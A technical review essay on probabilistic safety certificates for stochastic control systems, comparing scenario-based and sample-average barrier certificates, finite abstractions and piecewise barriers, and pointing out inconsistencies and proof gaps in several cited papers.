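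Two further techniques keep the linear program small. The first uses only the samples at the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the samples. For two-dimensional Gaussian noise, the hull of 1.6 million samples typically has about twenty corners. The second skips impossible combinations of starting piece, landing piece and sample, which make up most of the total and need no constraint. It uses an R-tree, a database structure that groups nearby boxes into larger and larger rectangles. If the possible next states miss a rectangle, the search can skip all the boxes inside it.

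With δ = 10⁻⁹, the method certified a safety probability of 0.995 for a neural network model of a pendulum, using 480 pieces and 45 seconds. It certified 0.976 for a deeper network with the same number of pieces, and 0.999 for Dubins' car with 1,000 pieces in just over six minutes. In a separate comparison on the smaller pendulum network, sample averaging certified 0.903 at δ = 10⁻³ and ran out of memory at 10⁻⁴, while the scenario method stayed at 0.995. The two methods gave almost equal results on a one-dimensional system with drift.

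These numbers don't fit the stated settings. The paper gives ε = 0.005 for its experiments, which would cap every ten-step certificate at about 0.95, but the drone and the vehicle both have ten-step certificates of 0.995. The ε actually used was probably 0.0005, as the conference paper's results suggest. Even that doesn't explain the car's ten-step certificate of 0.999, which would need an ε of at most about 0.0001 and, by the sufficient condition, about 80 million samples. Alternatively, the car may have been able to leave the grid of 1,000 boxes without penalty, as it could in the 2022 preprint.

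The argument also has two gaps. The first concerns the bounds on F, which enclose the next state (before noise) in a box. An affine piece of the barrier is largest at a corner of this box, but the program as printed checks only the corner with all the lower bounds and the corner with all the upper bounds. Both position coordinates of the car are uncertain, so if B rises with one and falls with the other, its largest value is at a corner that the program doesn't check. Adding the missing corners would fix this.

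The second gap is in the use of the convex hull. The paper argues that the inner samples can be dropped because the constraints are affine in the noise. This is true only if every sample sends the state to the same piece. Suppose F(x) = 0, the samples are −1, 0 and 1, and a narrow strip around 0 is unsafe. The outer samples put the state on either side of the strip and the inner one puts it inside, so dropping the inner sample loses the constraint that matters. Checking the finished barrier against all the samples would fix this, since a barrier that passes also solves the full program. Without these repairs, the pendulum and car figures should not count as proven bounds.

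### Whether sample averages can match the logarithmic rate

According to the 2024 paper, Hoeffding's inequality applies when the barrier is bounded, and it gives a sample count proportional to log(1/δ). The scenario method doesn't need this, since its rate comes from Campi and Garatti's theorem. But sample averaging could also use bounded barriers, so the comparison with Chebyshev's inequality may be unfair to sample averaging.

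For a single barrier with values between 0 and M and a single state, Hoeffding's inequality requires

N ≥ M² ln(1/δ)/(2τ²).

With M = 1, τ = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁹, this is about 414,000 samples. Chebyshev's inequality requires ten trillion, assuming the largest variance such a barrier can have.

The solver chooses a barrier whose average over the samples is low, so the average may be low only on those samples. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to how *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021), the longer version of Salamati and colleagues' paper, uses Chebyshev's inequality, so the existing sample average guarantees also need a better justification. Similarly, *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) limits its Hoeffding-based condition to functions of a special form because a control input that depends on the samples can make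 the terms of the average dependent on each other.

Drawing fresh samples after the barrier is fixed removes this problem, but Condition 4 has to hold at all safe states at once, and Hoeffding's inequality covers only one state at a time. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, use the inequality for systems with unknown F, but their guarantee covers only one step and most of the safe states. Their 2026 paper accounts for the solver's choice of barrier using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random noise. The sample count again grows only with log(1/δ), but the guarantee is for one state and one step. They argue that it extends to all states and many steps if the barrier is piecewise affine. However, their calculation uses the same affine piece before and after the step,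 so it doesn't cover noise that carries the state into another piece.

A logarithmic rate for sample averaging therefore looks achievable, though none of these papers proves it for a whole trajectory of a general non-linear system. Even then, the scenario method would scale better in another respect, because its sample count grows with 1/ε, while the count for averages grows with 1/τ². For a ceiling of 0.995 over ten steps, these factors are 2,000 and 4 million. However, averages can certify systems that the scenario program cannot, such as the random walk from the first section.

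### Doing without a model of the system

All of Mathiesen and colleagues' guarantees depend on knowing F, or bounds on it, and on the noise being added to F(x). Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026) drop both assumptions in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, which extends their conference paper, *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates and Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2024).

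A conditional mean embedding estimates the expected next value of B directly from observed transitions. It takes a weighted sum of B over the observed next states, with weights that depend on how similar each observed starting state is to x, as measured by a function called a kernel. To allow for errors, the barrier must satisfy condition 4 for every distribution within a certain radius of the estimate. The method works for black-box systems, and one of the two case studies uses a neural network controller.

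The guarantee holds only if the radius is large enough to include the true distribution, and in practice people often choose the radius by hand. The system also has to be regular enough for the chosen kernel, which is hard to verify for a real black box. The scenario method's only assumption about the noise is that the samples are independent.

Another weakness of the 2024 version is its computation time, which Mathiesen and colleagues point out grows with the cube of the number of samples, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. The 2026 version represents the barrier as a finite sum of sines and cosines, which turns the search into a linear program and lets the fast Fourier transform do much of the computation.

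## Why the certified probability falls below the true one

For the random walk in the first section, x² gives a certified probability 15 percentage points below the true one, although every step of that calculation is exact. The gap comes from the form of the bound, 1 − (η + cH). Laurenti and Lahijanian explain it by comparing the bound with the exact recursion from the first section, which uses dynamic programming (solving a problem backwards in time) to compute V_k(x), the probability of failure by step H from state x at step k.

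### Two sources of loss

The exact recursion for V_k starts at step H from the indicator function of the unsafe set, which is 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere. Suppose we start it from a barrier function B instead and call the resulting functions W_H = B, W_{H−1}, …, W₀. B is never below the indicator function, and averaging preserves this order, so W_k is never below V_k.

Computing W_k is as hard as computing V_k, so the barrier method only bounds it. By condition 4, each round of the recursion adds at most c at a safe state. After H rounds,

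V₀(x) ≤ W₀(x) ≤ B(x) + cH.

At the worst initial state, the right-hand side is η + cH. The first inequality is loose because B is larger than the indicator function. The second is loose because c is the largest expected increase in B anywhere in the safe set, and the bound adds c at every step, wherever the state is.

For the random walk with B(x) = x², the expected increase is 0.01 at every safe state, so using a single c for all of them adds almost no loss. Nearly all the loss comes from the choice of B, since W₀ is about 0.162 at the worst initial state, while the true probability of failure is 0.012.

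With the indicator function as the barrier, W₀ equals V₀, so the choice of B introduces no gap between them. However, a state at the edge of the safe set has a 50% chance of leaving in the next step, so c = 0.5. Over ten steps cH = 5, which makes the certificate useless, even though a walk that starts within 0.25 of the origin rarely gets near the edge in that time. A good barrier has to compromise between these two extremes.

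Laurenti and Lahijanian compared several methods on this walk. The table adds the result for x² from the first section.

| Method | Certified probability |
|---|---|
| Indicator function | 0 |
| SoS, degree 2 | 0.001 |
| SoS, degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| x², by hand | 0.8375 |
| SoS, degree 8 | 0.8379 |
| SoS, degrees 12 and 16 | 0.8386 |
| Neural barrier, two layers of 32 units | 0.802 |
| Finite abstraction, cells of width 0.1 | 0.751 |
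| Finite abstraction, cells of width 0.02 | 0.975 |
| True probability | 0.9884 |

The SoS results level off at 0.8386, only 0.0011 above the value for x². The degree-2 entry comes from the failed search in the first section, so it is not the best value a quadratic barrier can give.

### Why finite abstractions converge

A finite abstraction instead approximates the same recursion by dividing the safe set into cells and treating the unsafe set as one more cell. For each cell and time step, it computes a single upper bound on the probability of becoming unsafe from anywhere in that cell.

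The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the state is, so the abstraction, an interval Markov chain, stores a lower and an upper limit on this probability for each pair of cells. At each step back in time, the algorithm finds the worst distribution within these limits. It gives every destination cell its minimum probability, then assigns the remainder to the most dangerous cells first, up to their maximum.

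As the cells shrink, the worst point in a cell becomes hardly worse than any other, and the limits close in on the true probabilities. The algorithm also has no global c, since it computes a new value for each cell at each step. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the result converges to the true probability. In their proof, each step adds an error of at most Lw, where w is the cell width and L measures how fast the transition probabilities change with the starting state. (The proof applies a bound for one landing set to a sum over all the landing cells. For Gaussian noise and a Lipschitz F, the sum is still proportional to w, so convergence holds with a larger constant.)

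The formula requires about (DHL/t)ⁿ cells to keep the total error to at most t, where D is the width of the safe set and n the number of state variables. This is very pessimistic, since it would require about 6,000 cells to match the accuracy that the random walk's fine grid achieved with 100. Laurenti and Lahijanian recommend also computing an upper bound on safety, using the best distribution at each step instead of the worst. The actual error is then at most the gap between the two bounds.

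The main problem is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension n. A hundred cells per variable means 10,000 cells in two dimensions and a trillion in six, and the algorithm solves a small optimisation problem for every cell at every time step. Coarse grids need less computation but can do worse than a simple barrier (see the 0.751 in the table). The computation needed for SoS and neural barriers also grows steeply with n.

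### A ceiling that no barrier can pass

Laurenti and Lahijanian say that barriers have no convergence guarantee in general. For example, in a system without noise, the gap between the certified and true probabilities can remain even with the best possible barrier B.

Let the state drift at constant speed and become unsafe at step n. If H is less than n, the system is certainly safe for H steps. But B has to rise from at most η to at least 1 along the way, by at most c per step, so η + cn ≥ 1. Therefore

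η + cH ≥ η + (1 − η)H/n ≥ H/n,

and no barrier certifies more than 1 − H/n. If the state needs 20 steps to become unsafe, the certificate for ten steps is at most 0.5.

This happens because the four conditions don't depend on H, so the same B and c must also give a valid bound for n steps, when failure is certain. The bound on failure grows linearly with the number of steps, while the true probability of failure stays at zero until step n and then jumps to 1.

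The argument extends to noisy systems that leave the safe set after m steps on average. Adding up condition 4 until the exit gives η + cm ≥ 1, so the certified probability is at most 1 − H/m. The random walk takes about 106 steps on average to leave from 0.25, so no barrier of this form, however flexible, can certify more than about 0.91 for ten steps, which is below the fine abstraction's 0.975.

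### The benchmark with drift

The ceiling explains much of the weakest result in the 2024 paper by Mathiesen and colleagues. In their one-dimensional benchmark, the system starts within 0.5 of the origin and must stay within 2.5 for ten steps. It can drift by up to 0.05 per step in either direction, and the noise has standard deviation 0.01. Ten steps of drift can cover at most 0.5 of the 2 units between the starting region and the boundary, and the remaining 1.5 is 47 standard deviations of the accumulated noise. The true safety probability is therefore practically 1, but the certificate is 0.508.

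At full drift the state takes about 40 steps to leave the safe set, so the highest probability a barrier can certify is about 0.75. A barrier that rises evenly from 0 at |x| = 0.5 to 1 at |x| = 2.5 comes very close to this limit, because drift raises its value by 0.025 per step and the noise averages out.

The scenario method has to allow for the worst sample instead. If ε was 0.0005, as the previous section suggested, this benchmark needs roughly 230,000 samples, the largest of which is about 0.047. In the worst case, the barrier rises by (0.05 + 0.047)/2 = 0.0485 per step. Adding the margin ν of 0.0005 and multiplying by ten gives 0.49, or a certified probability of 0.51. About 0.25 of the loss comes from the ceiling and nearly all the rest from the worst sample, while the margin accounts for only 0.005.

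Sample averaging certified almost the same probability, 0.506, for a different reason. It removes the loss caused by the worst sample, but the quadratic barrier x²/6.25 is steep near the edge. This barrier has η = 0.04 and an expected increase of up to 0.0404 under full drift. With an error margin of 0.005 per step, these values give exactly 0.506.

The 0.508 is also lower than the bound proved by the scenario method. At this ε, the direct argument in the previous section shows that the safety probability is at least 0.995.

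### Piecewise constant barriers

A more flexible family of functions can reduce the loss from the choice of B. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) gives B one constant value on each cell of a grid. On the whole unsafe set it sets B to 1, the lowest value allowed there. A polynomial usually keeps rising outside the safe set, which increases its expected next value for no benefit.

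When B is constant on each cell, its expected next value is the sum of those constants, weighted by the probabilities of landing in each cell. The barrier must satisfy condition 4 for every set of probabilities within the kind of limits an abstraction uses. Linear programming duality turns this requirement into a single linear program. Mazouz and colleagues also offer two faster algorithms. One alternates between proposing a barrier and finding probabilities for which it fails condition 4, and the other uses gradient descent.

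Laurenti and his colleagues prove that, as the grid gets finer, the best piecewise constant barrier becomes at least as good as any continuous one. The table shows the best ten-step certificate they obtained with each type of barrier in their tests.

| System | Piecewise constant | Neural | SoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 variables | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Linear, 2 variables, two obstacles | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.075 |
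| Neural network pendulum, 2 variables | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Unicycle, 4 variables | 0.998 | not run | 0 |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables | 0.912 | not run | 0.900 |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables, two obstacles | 0.900 | not run | 0 |
| Quadrotor, 8 variables | 0.560 | not run | 0 |

The advantage over SoS is large when there are obstacles inside the safe set, because polynomials fit the obstacles' shapes poorly. The advantage over neural barriers is mainly speed. With 5,890 cells, both methods certified a probability of 0.929 on the linear system with obstacles, but gradient descent took about two minutes and the neural barrier about an hour. On a coarser grid of 900 cells, the neural barrier certified 0.792 and gradient descent only 0.494.

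The eight-variable result took about 11 hours of optimisation with 128,000 cells, equivalent to a grid with fewer than five divisions per variable. The true probability, estimated by simulation, is about 0.95. The unicycle and the six-variable quadrotor use time steps of 0.01 seconds, so their ten-step certificates cover only a tenth of a second.

These barriers still use a single c, so the ceiling of 1 − H/m applies to them too. Running the abstraction instead would require the same grid and the same limits on the transition probabilities, and its bound on that grid is never worse. If b is the barrier's value on a cell, the abstraction's failure bound there is at most b after zero rounds, and by condition 4 each further round adds at most c. After H rounds it is at most b + cH, which is the barrier's own bound. For ten steps the abstraction needs ten passes over the grid, while gradient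 descent repeats a similar calculation many more times. Mazouz and colleagues compare their method only with other barriers. A piecewise constant barrier has the advantage that one function covers every horizon, but their tests all use ten steps.

Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) released these three algorithms and an SoS solver in *StochasticBarrier.jl*, an open-source toolbox for systems with additive Gaussian noise. They tested it on more than 30 cases with up to six state variables. Its SoS solver handles polynomials up to degree 30 and was 5 to 1,000 times faster than PRoTECT, the closest competing tool. Their abstract gives a speedup of up to 10,000 times, which the results section doesn't support. In some cases, the certified probability rose from 0 to 1. The toolbox makes it practical to search larger families of barriers, so it also reduces only the loss from the choice of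 B.

### Letting the allowance vary

The second source of loss requires a change to condition 4. One option is to let the permitted increase grow with B:

E[B(F(x) + v)] ≤ rB(x) + c at every safe state.

If r is at least 1 and c at least 0, the probability of failure is at most r^H η + c(1 + r + … + r^(H−1)). The usual condition has r = 1. With r > 1, the allowed increase in B is large near the unsafe set, where B is already large, and small near the initial set.

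This removes the ceiling. In the noise-free example, take c = 0 and let B double at every step until it reaches 1 at step n. The certificate is then 1 − 2^(H−n), which is practically 1 if n is 40 and H is 10. For the random walk, take

B(x) = cosh(7.5x)/cosh(7.5),

where cosh(z) is the average of e^z and e^(−z). Gaussian noise multiplies the expected value of this function by exactly 1.325 per step, so c = 0 again. Over ten steps it certifies about 0.94, more than any barrier with r = 1 can.

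In *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, Chen, Li and Yin (2025) study this family of conditions using the same recursion as Laurenti and Lahijanian. Earlier versions of the conditions placed a restriction on r and c that was needed only at unsafe states. Chen and colleagues replace it with a weaker requirement on B at those states, and search for polynomials that satisfy it.

The new requirement improves the bound only slightly. On a system whose true failure probability is 0.232, it gives a best bound on failure of 0.5891, compared with 0.5903 under the earlier conditions. The difference is larger when r is badly chosen. At r = 0.99, the bound is 0.592 with the new requirement and 0.743 without it. On a random walk over 20 steps, the new requirement made no difference. Raising r from 1 to about 1.04 lowered the bound on failure from 0.21 to 0.19, but an earlier condition with r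 > 1 gave the same result. The true failure probability there is roughly 0.04, so the bound from a degree-4 polynomial is still far too high.

A more thorough change is to use a different function at each time step. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* does this to bound the probability of reaching a target within H steps without first becoming unsafe. Each step has its own allowance, and the bound subtracts the sum of these allowances instead of H times the largest.

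For safety alone, the same idea would use functions B₀, …, B_H. Choosing B_k = V_k would make every allowance zero and the bound exact, so this approach can reduce both sources of loss. A finite abstraction is a certificate of this kind, with piecewise constant functions and no allowances. The 2026 paper uses polynomials instead, which avoids the grid, but its method has to find H + 1 functions, and each polynomial may still fit its V_k badly.

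In *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) reverse the inequalities for discrete-time systems to get an upper bound on the safety probability. They also drop an earlier requirement that the function be bounded, which had ruled out polynomials on unbounded state spaces. The upper bound doesn't improve the certificate, but it can show how much room for improvement is left.

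### Choosing the controller as well

So far the controller has been fixed. Choosing it together with the barrier makes condition 4 much harder to handle, because the controller determines the next state, where B is evaluated. For the system x[k+1] = x[k] + u + v with the controller u = −gx and the barrier B(x) = bx², the expected next value of B is b(1 − g)²x² plus b times the noise variance. This is linear in b for a fixed g and convex in g for a fixed b, but it isn't convex in both together, so a solver can get stuck at a solution far from the best.

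Many methods alternate between finding a barrier for the current controller and improving the controller for that barrier. This avoids solving for both at once but doesn't guarantee the best pair. The backward recursion avoids this difficulty because the values at step k + 1 are already known when it chooses an action at step k, so it can pick the action with the lowest worst-case probability of failure. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the best controller needs neither randomness nor memory of past states, and that the abstraction's failure bound converges to the lowest achievable failure probability as the grid gets finer. With a continuous range of actions, however, finding the best one in each cell can be hard.

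Piecewise barriers make the joint problem easier. In *Data-Driven Permissible Safe Control with Barrier Certificates* (2024), Mazouz and colleagues learn an unknown system from data using Gaussian process regression, which also estimates the error of the learned model. They then remove the worst control actions one at a time until the remaining set meets the required safety probability. Another controller can choose among these permitted actions for some other goal. More data makes the learned model more accurate and the permitted set larger.

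*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025), by Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, finds a single controller and its barrier together. It allows a continuous, bounded range of actions and uses duality to turn the joint search into a linear program, which avoids alternating between the two. The 2026 paper on time-varying certificates also optimises the controller and certificate together, using SoS polynomials without a grid.
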